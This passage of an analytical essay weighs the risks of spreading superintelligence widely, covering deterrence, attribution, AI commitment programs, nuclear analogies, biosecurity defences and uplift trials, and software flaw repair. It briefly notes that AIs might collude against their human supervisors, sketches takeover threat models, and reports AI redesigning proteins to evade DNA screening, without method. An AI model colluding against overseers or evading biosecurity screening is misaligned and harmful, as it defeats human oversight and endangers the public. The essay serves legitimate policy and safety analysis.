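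Herd told Cankaya that the argument assumes victims can survive an attack, punish the attacker and monitor everywhere it might prepare. A superintelligence could hide factories and backups from its rivals, and a ruthless enough holder would not care about retaliation that left those intact. As *L* falls towards zero, the detection chance needed to deter an attack rises towards 100 percent. Herd accepted that Cankaya's reasoning might hold while AI is roughly at human level, and could continue to hold if those systems helped people agree not to build anything stronger.

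This objection is strongest against a holder with little to lose. A government has cities, citizens and an economy that it can't move underground, and most company executives have families. For them *L* is large even if some of their machines would survive. But with thousands of holders, deterrence has to work on all of them, and only defence can stop any who don't fear punishment. If punishment is unreliable, detection is most valuable early, when other holders can still interrupt preparations for an attack.

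### Retaliating against the right party

The American defence official William Lynn pointed out in 2010 that a missile can be traced to its sender but a computer virus usually can't. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) models a defender who faces several possible attackers and sees only an imperfect clue about which one struck. Retaliating against the guilty party brings the defender some benefit, and retaliating against an innocent one brings a loss. If the benefit is 0.3 and the loss is 0.7, the defender should retaliate only when it is more than 70 percent sure who attacked. It should therefore do nothing if the clues point equally to two suspects, and spreading superintelligence could produce thousands of suspects.

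When there are more suspects, one attacker's growing aggression can also draw suspicion away from the others, who can then attack with less fear of punishment. Baliga and colleagues describe this as hiding behind the most suspicious party. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses to attack the opening ceremony's computers at the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was a plausible culprit because it had already hacked Sony Pictures. A single notorious holder of superintelligence could provide similar cover for the other holders.

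Mistakes can be dangerous too. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq, hackers broke into American military networks through computers in Abu Dhabi. Investigators at first blamed Iraq, and the government sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where it found a room full of servers. The hackers turned out to be two 16-year-olds in San Francisco and an 18-year-old Israeli.

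Better detection doesn't always strengthen deterrence. Baliga and colleagues find that reducing false alarms always does, as does detecting more attacks and identifying who launched them. But if a defender starts detecting attacks that are hard to trace, it may become less sure whom to blame for other attacks, and so retaliate less often. Announcing a retaliation policy in advance helps. The defender should aim the extra threats at the potential attackers who are easiest to identify and deter, even if others are more aggressive.

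AI could improve both forensic work and forgery, and it is hard to say which it would improve more. Speed is a clearer problem for deterrence. Gordeychik (2026), in *Machine-Speed Cyber and Poisoned Cognition*, argues that identifying and punishing an attacker takes longer than the attack itself. If a first strike disables its victim in an hour, identifying the attacker a month later deters nobody unless some other power is able and willing to punish it. Holders could avoid the delay by letting their AIs retaliate immediately, but that risks what the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage calls a "flash war" in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He warns that automated systems could react to each other so quickly that they do serious harm before any human understands what is happening.

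### Could AIs make promises that people cannot?

If holders could bind themselves not to attack, they would depend less on threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* notes that states have no reliable way to do this. Software might do better, because one program can read another's code.

Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma version of the example, where a lone striker gets 4, each holder hands its decision to a program that can read the other's code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a program called CliqueBot, which cooperates only if the other program is identical to itself. If both holders submit CliqueBot, both wait and get 3. A holder that submits anything else makes its opponent strike, and can get at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so peace holds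 even in a single round. But CliqueBot would also strike if the other program differed from it by one comma, even if that program would have waited.

DupocBot is more flexible. It looks for a mathematical proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and it strikes if it finds none. Andrew Critch and colleagues proved in 2022 that two DupocBots will cooperate if the permitted proofs are long enough, even though each one's decision seems to depend on the other's. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that, in theory, programs of this kind can sustain in one round any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself. Without them, players usually need to meet repeatedly to sustain such outcomes.

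Real rivals would not see each other's full code. Duclaux and colleagues therefore also tested programs that had only partial information about their opponents, and found that more transparency led to more cooperation. These experiments used a simple game, much simpler than negotiations between superintelligent systems. The researchers also worried about AIs cooperating against the people who supervise them, which the same transparency could make easier.

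A more basic difficulty is checking that the code a holder shows is the code it runs. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* suggests that an AI could let its counterpart examine copies of it until the counterpart was satisfied. But a holder could show its rivals a peaceful copy and secretly run a different one. An intent-aligned system would also break a treaty if its holder ordered it to, so even an accurate copy proves little unless the commitment binds the holder.

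The same article's other suggestion would do that. The parties could jointly build a new AI whose goal is to carry out their treaty. But if it were strong enough to enforce the treaty against all of them, they would have created a single power and would no longer be independent holders who check each other. They would also have to be very sure they had written the treaty correctly.

Smaller agreements look more practical. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) treats promises between AI agents as "cheap talk", because people can create and delete agents at will and an agent may have no lasting reputation to lose. It instead tests agents that negotiate and carry out their own contracts. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, go further by enforcing the agreed limits whenever an agent interacts with a system, so neither party has to trust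 or inspect the other's agent. This could work well for buying services or delegating work, but it would not stop someone from building weapons in a hidden factory, which would be outside the system that enforces the contract.

Holders that can make binding promises can also make binding threats. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that this could encourage extortion, and that a threat may be most convincing when no human can call it off, which is disastrous if a false alarm triggers it. Parties may even race to commit first. If two holders each commit irrevocably to fight unless they get 60 percent of some resource, they will fight. A holder that hides its strength may also provoke an attack it could have deterred. DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, study programs that can make revealing private information part of the bargain.

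Jervis recommends two older methods that need no new mathematics. One is inspections, which relieve immediate fears and give warning of later dangers. The other is breaking a large deal into many small ones. For example, two holders could each shut down 2 percent of their military computers every month and check the other's progress before continuing, so neither would lose much if the other cheated. Rendall and colleagues think advanced AI could help monitor such agreements. But somebody has to do the inspecting, and that is far easier with five holders than with five thousand.

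### What nine nuclear states show

Nuclear weapons are the best evidence that rivals can live for a long time with the means to destroy each other. Jervis argues that a reliable ability to retaliate has much the same effect as easy defence, which nuclear weapons do not provide. It is fairly cheap, and both sides can have it at once. Neither has to match every increase in the other's arsenal or rush to strike in a crisis. Missiles on submarines are especially good for this, because they can destroy cities in retaliation but are not much use against the other side's submarines.

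Deterrence requires weapons that can survive a first strike. Hudson Institute's *The New Nuclear Age* quotes the strategist Thomas Schelling on the fear of being "a poor second for not going first". Accurate missiles with several warheads made that fear worse. Suppose two countries have 100 missiles each, and each warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying the missile it is aimed at. With one warhead per missile, an attacker uses its whole arsenal to destroy about 80 of the other side's missiles. With ten warheads per missile, it can destroy that many using only ten missiles and keep 90. A cyberweapon could give the attacker an even larger advantage, since one flaw may open every computer that runs the same software.

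Holders of superintelligence might protect their ability to retaliate by keeping copies of their systems offline in many places. But those copies would also help an attacker survive retaliation. Jervis points out that deterrence reverses the usual labels, so anything that protects a country from punishment counts as offensive. This is why the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences.

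In the Perry World House volume, James Fearon lists countermeasures that could keep nuclear deterrence working. A country could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, choose its plans at random, or smuggle bombs into an enemy's cities if missile defence became too good. An attacker would also have to make a disarming strike work the first time, without a realistic test. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders. Rendall and colleagues object that he discounts the threat because superintelligence is hard to imagine, though something hard to imagine may still be likely. If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons could restrain even a holder of superintelligence, but they would protect only the nine states that have them and any allies those states are willing to defend.

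The absence of nuclear war so far is weaker evidence that deterrence works than it seems. If the risk had been 1 percent a year since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, the chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war would be 46 percent, so the record is compatible with a risk that high. Over the next 200 years, the same annual risk would mean an 87 percent chance of war. Rendall and colleagues consider it nearly certain that deterrence will eventually fail, and worry that its success so far has made governments complacent.

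There are also only nine nuclear states, which form 36 pairs that could come into conflict, while a hundred holders of superintelligence would form 4,950. The nuclear states acquired their weapons over about six decades and had time to set up hotlines and sign treaties. Brundage expects AI to change the strategic situation within weeks or months, which would leave its holders much less time to learn how to avoid a war.

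## Could one attacker harm everyone despite everyone else's defences?

Deterrence works on people who expect to be punished and would mind it. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain, killing himself and 149 others. He intended to die, so no threat of prison could have stopped him. Other attackers expect not to be caught. After someone mailed anthrax to American journalists and senators in 2001, killing five people, the FBI pursued the wrong man for years. It took almost seven years to settle on a government scientist, who killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. Someone who releases a pathogen by accident never weighed the punishment.

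According to the policy analysis described in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), governments may be able to block a lone attacker by cutting off information and materials, but they mostly can't block another state's weapons programme that way, so they have to deter it. Spreading superintelligence would give lone attackers much better information, so stopping them would depend more on other defences.

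### How good would the defences have to be?

The earlier illustration gave each holder a one-in-a-million chance per year of devastating civilisation, and left out defences. If that is instead the chance of an attempt, a million holders make about one attempt a year on average. If defences stop a share *s* of attempts, the yearly chance that at least one succeeds, with *n* holders, is about

1 − e^(−*n*(1 − *s*)/1,000,000).

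With a million holders, defences that stop 99 percent of attempts leave a risk of about 1 percent a year. Other numbers of holders need very different defences to reach the same risk:

| Holders | Average attempts per year | Share of attempts that defences must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | None |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 million | 1 | 99% |
| 100 million | 100 | 99.99% |
| 8 billion | 8,000 | 99.9999% |

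Even a risk of 1 percent a year adds up to a 63 percent chance of catastrophe over a century. To keep the century's risk near 1 percent, a million holders would need defences that stop 99.99 percent of attempts.

The answer depends as much on the one-in-a-million guess as on the number of holders. If the true rate were one in a hundred million, the risk from a million holders would be about 1 percent a year even without defences. The rate would probably rise as access widened from the first thousand holders, companies and governments with a lot to lose, to the last billion, who would include nearly everyone who wants to kill strangers.

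For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters, including virologists and biosecurity experts, how likely people were to cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. A major outbreak was one that caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, which is far short of devastating civilisation. The median answer was 0.3 percent, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005 to 1 percent. If a billion people are in a position to try, a risk of 0.3 percent a year is roughly one such outbreak per 330 billion person-years. The risk is this low partly because few people want to cause an epidemic and partly because few know how, and superintelligence would remove much of the second protection.

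However, only some holders may matter for any particular weapon. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) observes that progress in biological AI increasingly depends on private datasets, which could keep the most advanced capabilities with a few well-funded companies. Biological capability would then not have spread widely, even if general-purpose AI had, and the first rows of the table would be more relevant to biology than the last.

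### Is one gap enough?

Several imperfect defences can together provide good protection. ScholarPeer describes an analysis with nine layers of defence. If each layer independently stopped only 40 percent of attempts, about 1 percent would get through all nine. Safety engineers call this the Swiss cheese model, because a hole in one slice usually lies over solid cheese in the next.

A defence that stops 99 percent of attacks might give every attacker a 1 percent chance of success, or it might block 99 of 100 methods completely and leave one open. In the second case, an attacker who asks a superintelligence which method is open will succeed every time.

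*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, a July 2025 study from the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, proposes a "single domain theorem". If attackers can win in one domain, and winning there is enough to take over the world, the defenders' strength in every other domain makes no difference. This is nearly true by definition, so the dispute is over whether such a domain exists. The study suggests that an extremely deadly bioweapon might qualify. The critic who replied to *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* could not imagine any weapon that would let a terrorist cell defeat an army. But someone who only wants to kill people doesn't have to defeat an army or govern anyone afterwards, so there may be more ways to cause a catastrophe than to take over.

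Defenders also have to obey the law. An attacker's AI can hijack other people's computers, empty bank accounts and trick people into helping it. The owner of an obedient defensive AI would be liable if it did the same. The Observatory's study considers who might run a defensive AI. A security company can guard its clients' machines but do little outside them. The police can act only once somebody breaks the law, and only on their own territory. An army can act abroad, but it risks starting a war. Defenders do have advantages that criminals lack, including lawful funding, public trust and the cooperation of the authorities. Governments could also allow defensive AIs more freedom, but an AI with permission to enter any computer or building would give its operator much of the concentrated power that diffusion is supposed to prevent.

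The study rates the present balance in six areas:

| Domain | Who has the advantage now? | What might help defenders | What could decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Attackers, strongly | Faster detection and locally made countermeasures | Whether detection can keep up with the creation of pathogens |
| Computer networks | Attackers, moderately | Automatic repair and mathematical checking of code | How quickly people adopt the defences |
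| Mass persuasion | Unclear, perhaps attackers | AI that checks claims | Whether truth tends to win |
| Persuading individuals | Unclear | Personal AI advisers | Whether AI can overcome strong convictions |
| Physical attack | Depends on the situation | Surveillance, hardened buildings and anti-drone weapons | Whether somebody invents a new kind of weapon |
| Control of economic resources | Uncertain | Getting trustworthy AIs into key industries first | How much money and equipment a takeover needs |

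The study calls these ratings speculative and the list of domains illustrative. It offers no measurements to support the ratings and was written with AI help, so the table is best read as a list of questions to investigate. The rating for biology does match the view of Hendrycks and colleagues. Overall, the study concludes that the balance is uncertain, and that a world of many AIs could therefore face an existential threat even after somebody solves alignment.

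### Does defence cost too much?

*Would concentration of power be bad* adds that an attacker can spend everything on whichever threat the defenders have neglected, while the defenders have to pay to prepare for all of them. Starting two pandemics at once costs little more than starting one, but being ready for two is much harder than being ready for one. Similarly, an enemy can defeat a very expensive system of missile interceptors by building faster missiles or more of them, or by hiding a bomb in a shipping container.

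According to the essay, defensive spending has to grow exponentially as threats and attackers multiply, while offensive spending grows only linearly. The claim about defence seems too strong. If every threat needs its own defence and each defence costs the same, doubling the number of threats doubles the spending. Spending would grow exponentially if defenders had to prepare separately for every combination of threats, since ten threats can combine in 1,023 ways. Some combinations do need extra preparation, because patients from two simultaneous epidemics would need the same hospital beds, but an air filter that catches one virus will usually catch the other.

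Defenders can also afford to spend far more than attackers. Suppose there are 100 threats, guarding against each costs $10 billion a year, and an attacker needs only $100,000. The defenders would spend $1 trillion a year, ten million times as much as the attacker. That is still less than 1 percent of the world's annual output, and less than half of the roughly $2.7 trillion that governments spent on their armed forces in 2024.

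The cost argument is much stronger if some threat has no workable defence at any price. The essay criticises d/acc, Buterin's programme of speeding up defensive, decentralised technology. It accepts that sewage monitoring, screening of DNA orders and identity checks on customers might more or less solve the problem of ordinary bioweapons. But it predicts that a superintelligence would find other cheap weapons, such as swarms of insect-sized drones, and argues that spreading AI would be a mistake if even one of them had no defence. This is the same argument as the single domain theorem. Nobody yet knows whether such a weapon exists, but because diffusion is hard to reverse, its advocates need stronger evidence than the lack of a known example.

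### Could cleaner air stop an engineered disease?

Buterin makes the opposite case in *My response to AI 2027*, with some numbers. He wants defences that "armor the sheep" instead of hunting down every wolf, partly because a hunt needs a single power watching everyone. For diseases that spread through the air, he suggests three measures:

1. Ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light could cut transmission fourfold.
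2. Sensors that tell people within hours that they have an infection, so that they can stay away from others, could cut it threefold.
3. Even a simple boost to the immune defences of the nose, throat and lungs could cut it by a factor of 1.5.

Together these give an 18-fold cut (4 × 3 × 1.5), which Buterin rounds to "perhaps 10-20x". He says this would be enough to stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles.

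A disease's basic reproduction number is the average number of people one patient infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak grows if the number is above 1 and dies out if it is below. Estimates for measles usually fall between 12 and 18. An 18-fold cut would bring that down to between 0.67 and 1, so Buterin's claim just about holds. A 10-fold cut, his lower figure, would leave it between 1.2 and 1.8, and measles would keep spreading. In the simplest epidemic model, it would eventually infect between 31 and 73 percent of a population with no immunity.

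Even the smaller cut would slow an outbreak a lot. At a reproduction number of 15, one case leads to a million new cases in about five rounds of infection, which is about two months for measles at roughly 12 days per round. At 1.8 it takes about 24 rounds, or nine months, and at 1.2 about 76 rounds, or two and a half years. Covid's original strain had a reproduction number of around 3, so a 10-fold cut would have stopped it easily.

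These results assume that the measures reach everybody. If they reach only some people and places, the unprotected remainder soon dominates. Suppose each measure works as Buterin hopes wherever people install or use it, and has no effect elsewhere. If it covers a share *c* of transmission and cuts that part by a factor *f*, the fraction that remains is (1 − *c*) + *c*/*f*. Multiplying the three fractions gives this:

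| Coverage of each measure | Overall cut | Disease that starts at 3 | Measles (12 to 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18-fold | 0.17 | 0.67 to 1.0 |
| 90% | 11-fold | 0.27 | 1.1 to 1.6 |
| 80% | 7.3-fold | 0.41 | 1.6 to 2.5 |
| 60% | 3.8-fold | 0.79 | 3.2 to 4.8 |
| 40% | 2.2-fold | 1.3 | 5.3 to 8.0 |

At 60 percent coverage, the measures would stop something like the first Covid strain but would not come close to stopping measles. An attacker with a superintelligence would presumably aim for a disease closer to measles. The table's figures are also a little optimistic, because they are calculated as if the gaps in coverage were random. The gaps would actually cluster in poor countries, crowded housing and families who refuse the sensors, and a disease can circulate within such groups for a long time. The effects of the three measures may also overlap. Patients who stay at home after a warning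 mainly infect the people they live with, and better ventilation in offices wouldn't prevent those infections.

Buterin doesn't estimate the cost, but if the equipment cost $200 a person, protecting eight billion people would cost $1.6 trillion plus maintenance. That is a lot to spend on insurance, but the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2022 that Covid would cost the world nearly $14 trillion in lost output by the end of 2024. Cleaner air would also reduce colds and flu every year, even if nobody attacked. Cost is therefore a weaker objection than the difficulty of getting equipment into hundreds of millions of buildings and persuading people to keep it running.

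The example also covers only part of biology, since someone could spread disease through food, water or insects, or attack crops. Buterin acknowledges that his argument does not cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules. In December 2024, 38 scientists urged colleagues not to create mirror bacteria, because immune systems might fail to recognise them. Filters should catch a mirror bacterium just as well as an ordinary one, but it might also live in soil and water, where filters would not help. Buterin replies that drones and mirror life could not produce a sudden, complete victory and that it is easier to see how to defend against them. This might be enough to deter an AI that wants to rule the world, but it is less reassuring about someone who would be satisfied with a slow catastrophe.

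### How much does AI help a novice?

The risk also depends on how many people could make such a weapon. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money, trained scientists and its own laboratories. Yet when it sprayed anthrax over a Tokyo neighbourhood in 1993, it used a harmless vaccine strain, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. If AI can supply the expertise that Aum lacked, far more people could make a working weapon.

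*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test, in a real laboratory, of whether AI helps novices do biology. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models, without the models' usual safety filters. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

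With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked, but both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed had expected more successes, with a median prediction of 27 percent for the AI group. Virologists expected 40 percent. After learning the result, the forecasters who answered again lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

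AI makes a much bigger difference to work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems that involved no laboratory work, allowing up to 13 hours for the hardest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts who had no AI on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

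One explanation for the gap between the two studies is tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire only through hands-on practice. If it explained the whole gap, better AI would not help novices much. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the laboratory trial and found that bad advice also contributed. In one task, participants had to choose the right materials before doing any manual work. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right ones, and only 12 of them (21 percent) succeeded. But the participants' notebooks showed that many had asked for several items and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a workable plan, so the success rate at the manual stage may have been as high as 41 percent. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that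 misled people.

The trial is therefore weak evidence about the AI available at the end of 2026, and weaker still about superintelligence. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the simplest kinds of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills, which makes inexperience a poor safeguard. Machines may eventually do the physical work as well. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a plain-language request into an experiment and run the equipment. People still had to build it, restock it and deal with breakdowns, and its demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells. It doesn't show that a novice could do anything dangerous there, but it does show that the need for hands-on laboratory skill is likely to be the next barrier to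 fall.

Other evidence is mixed. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) collects trials with human participants since 2023. Two from 2024 found no significant benefit from AI, but in a 2025 trial people scored 2.53 times as well with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times as well with the smaller Sonnet 4. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, had already concluded that existing models could guide a motivated person towards a weapon. The laboratory trial is evidence against the strongest version of that claim for complete novices in 2025, but novices may not be the greatest concern. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the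 answers.

Reported misuse also seems to come from skilled users. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that Anthropic disrupted five cases between December 2025 and August 2026 in which people used its models in ways that could have supported biological weapons. In two of them, researchers wanted help with experiments that make dangerous viruses more dangerous. Anthropic did not think an attack was imminent. It linked the cases to state actors who routinely got around its access controls, and said that it was hard to tell harmful intentions from legitimate ones.

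Developers often judge a new model by how much danger it adds to what people can already get. In one trial, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared how well novices could plan a biological attack with Beam and with Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. Reflection acknowledges that the trial was too small for statistical significance and involved no laboratory work. The comparison makes sense for one release, since withholding Beam achieves little if Kimi K3 is just as useful to an attacker, but it can mislead over many releases. If ten successive models each help attackers 10 percent more than the one before, every release looks acceptable, but the last model helps 2.6 times as much as the one available before the first release.

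Forecasters expect the risk of a major outbreak to rise more slowly than novices' skill. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine a later trial in which AI raised novices' success from 5 to 25 percent. Their median estimate of the risk rose only from 0.3 to 0.7 percent a year, and to 1.3 percent if half the novices succeeded. The forecasters evidently think that a lack of motive, or difficulty with materials and planning, would still stop most people. A superintelligence could help with materials and planning too, so these figures probably understate the effect of giving one to everybody.

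### What could screening and monitoring stop?

An attacker without a suitable pathogen may need to order DNA, which gives suppliers a chance to refuse. Screening software compares each order with a list of dangerous sequences, and a careful supplier also checks who the customer is. These checks need no advanced AI, so governments could require them long before superintelligence arrives. Much existing screening is voluntary. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members screen orders, has said that its members have about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. An attacker can go to a supplier in the other 20 percent, so this figure doesn't measure the share of attackers that screening stops.

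AI also makes the screening software easier to fool. In 2025 scientists at Microsoft and elsewhere reported that AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening tools missed many of them. After developers updated the tools, the tools caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. On its own, that falls short of the 99 percent that a million holders would require. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents have since done better than the typical expert on tasks that included evading this kind of screening. Defenders can use the same agents to find the gaps first, but this helps only if suppliers install the updates.

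Monitoring is meant to catch whatever gets past screening. Many cities test their sewage for disease, mostly with methods that look for genetic sequences scientists already know. Buterin points out that these methods would miss a completely new virus, so he wants sensors that read all the genetic material in a sample. More sensitive systems also give earlier warning. If an outbreak doubles every three days, detecting it when one person in 100,000 is infected, rather than one in 1,000, gives about 20 days' more warning.

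Whether 20 days is enough depends on what people can do in that time. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid virus in January 2020, and the first people outside clinical trials received a fully tested vaccine that December. Companies designed vaccines within weeks, so testing and manufacturing caused most of the delay. Superintelligence might shorten both, but regulators would have to trust its predictions about safety, and people would still have to deliver billions of doses.

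The time needed to install defences is the biggest weakness in the case for spreading superintelligence quickly. Suppose a million people get it on the same day and together make one attack attempt a year, while defences improve steadily from stopping nothing to stopping 99 percent of attempts. If that improvement takes ten years, about five attacks will succeed on average, and the chance that none succeeds is well under 1 percent. If it takes one year, there is still a 40 percent chance that at least one succeeds. Buterin expects powerful AI to speed up installation enormously, and it may, but air filters can't reach a million people in an afternoon, as a model can. Defences would have to be largely in place before a million people had superintelligence.

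## What does computer security show about attack and defence so far?

Computer security offers the best evidence on whether defences can be ready in time, because attackers and defenders there already use strong AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a tool for finding software flaws may also help criminals exploit them. If everyone had an equally good tool, attackers and defenders would both improve, and it isn't obvious who would gain more.

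### What if both sides search harder?

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, treat computer security as a search for flaws. Attackers look for zero-days, which are flaws that a program's developers and users don't know about. Defenders look for the same flaws to repair them. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if he has found it and the defender hasn't.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side finds a random share *f* of them. The attacker finds 100 × *f*, and the defender has missed a share 1 − *f* of those. On average, the number the attacker can use is

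100 × *f* × (1 − *f*).

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently. If each finds 10 percent, the attacker finds on average 9 flaws that the defender missed. That number rises to 25 when each finds 50 percent, and falls back to 9 when each finds 90 percent. When both sides search only a little, they mostly find different flaws, so better tools help the attacker. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, few remain for the attacker to find alone.

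Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the same pattern in ground wars. France did not extend the Maginot Line fortifications along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have closed it.

The outcome is very different when one side has better tools:

| Attacker finds | Defender finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
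|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 90% | 9 |
| 90% | 10% | 81 |
| 10% | 90% | 1 |

The worst case by far is an attacker with a strong tool that defenders lack, which is a good reason to give defenders AI. But equal access doesn't produce the best case, in which defenders are well ahead. Even nine usable flaws may be plenty for an attacker who needs only one. With equal tools, both sides would have to find about 99 percent of the flaws before the average number of usable flaws fell below one. Some attacks need several flaws at once, though. The Stuxnet attack on an Iranian nuclear site used four zero-days in Windows.

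Having many searchers may also favour defence, because one honest person who reports a flaw can protect everyone. Suppose 100 people, ten of them attackers, each have a tool that finds a random 10 percent of the flaws. The attackers would together find about 65 percent of the flaws. But the chance that all 90 honest searchers miss a particular flaw is 0.9⁹⁰, or less than one in 10,000, so the attackers would have almost no unreported flaws to exploit. This is a strong argument for wide access to AI that finds flaws, provided that someone fixes the flaws that honest searchers report.

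### Finding a flaw doesn't repair it

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, nobody introduces new flaws during the search, and a flaw stops being useful as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, someone has to confirm the flaw and write a repair, and then every user has to install it. Let *r* be the share of the defender's discoveries that are safe everywhere before an attacker can use them. The attacker can then use 100 × *f* × (1 − *r* × *f*) flaws:

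| Share each side finds | All repaired in time | Half repaired in time | 12% repaired in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 | 47 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 | 80 |

If defenders fix in time half or less of the flaws they find, the attacker's total keeps rising however good both sides' tools become, and the promised shift in the defender's favour never happens.

A published repair can help attackers for a while, because they can compare the old and new versions to see what changed, then attack anyone who hasn't updated. If software runs on a billion devices and half of those still unrepaired are updated each month, 125 million are still exposed after three months.

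### Does software favour defence in the end?

Buterin expects this delay to eventually matter much less. He argues in *My response to AI 2027* that the "endgame" of cybersecurity strongly favours defence, because developers can check a program before anyone else sees it. If very capable bug-finding tools are openly available, a developer can run one on each new version and release only code that passes. Attackers with the same tool would find nothing, and users would not need to install urgent fixes. AI could also help prove mathematically that critical code meets its specification.

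Buterin accepts that two kinds of flaw will remain. Some come from misjudging what people want, as when a payment system works as specified but lets the wrong employee approve a transfer. Others will remain in less important programs, because companies will prefer writing more code to making it safer. He doesn't think either exception applies to systems that keep people alive. He acknowledges that he is more optimistic than most experts, and that a superintelligent bug-finder available only to attackers would find many flaws in the short term. His argument therefore depends on developers having tools about as good as the attackers', but not on everyone else having them.

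Old systems are harder to protect this way. A hospital scanner may run for 20 years and outlast the company that made its software, leaving no developer to check the software or fix it. Superintelligence might rewrite the software, but someone would still have to test the new version and install it on a machine that patients need every day.

Some organisations also won't use the tools available to them. A small town's water company, for example, may have the same AI as a criminal gang but nobody with time to run it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) looks at organisations with weak defences and notes that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters in practice only if companies invest in defence, and that an attacker who invests will gain on a defender who doesn't.

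### What early access achieved in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic began giving selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was not yet willing to release, so that they could secure important software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. This is close to what Buterin describes, since Mozilla controls the code and can send updates directly to users.

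Progress was much slower in open-source software, much of which is maintained by volunteers. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had repaired 75 of them. Repairing a serious flaw took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic concluded that the bottleneck was people's capacity to check reports and to write and install repairs.

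Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, records the company's May totals for flaws of every severity in open-source software, and Anthropic (2026) gives the same totals for November:

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to developers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Share repaired | 6% | 12% |
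| Reported flaws not known to be repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been repaired doubled, but the backlog of unrepaired ones tripled. Taken at face value, a 12 percent repair rate would put open-source software in the last column of the earlier table, where better tools for both sides mainly help attackers. That is probably too pessimistic, because many of the reports were recent, some developers repair flaws without announcing it, and the backlog includes minor flaws.

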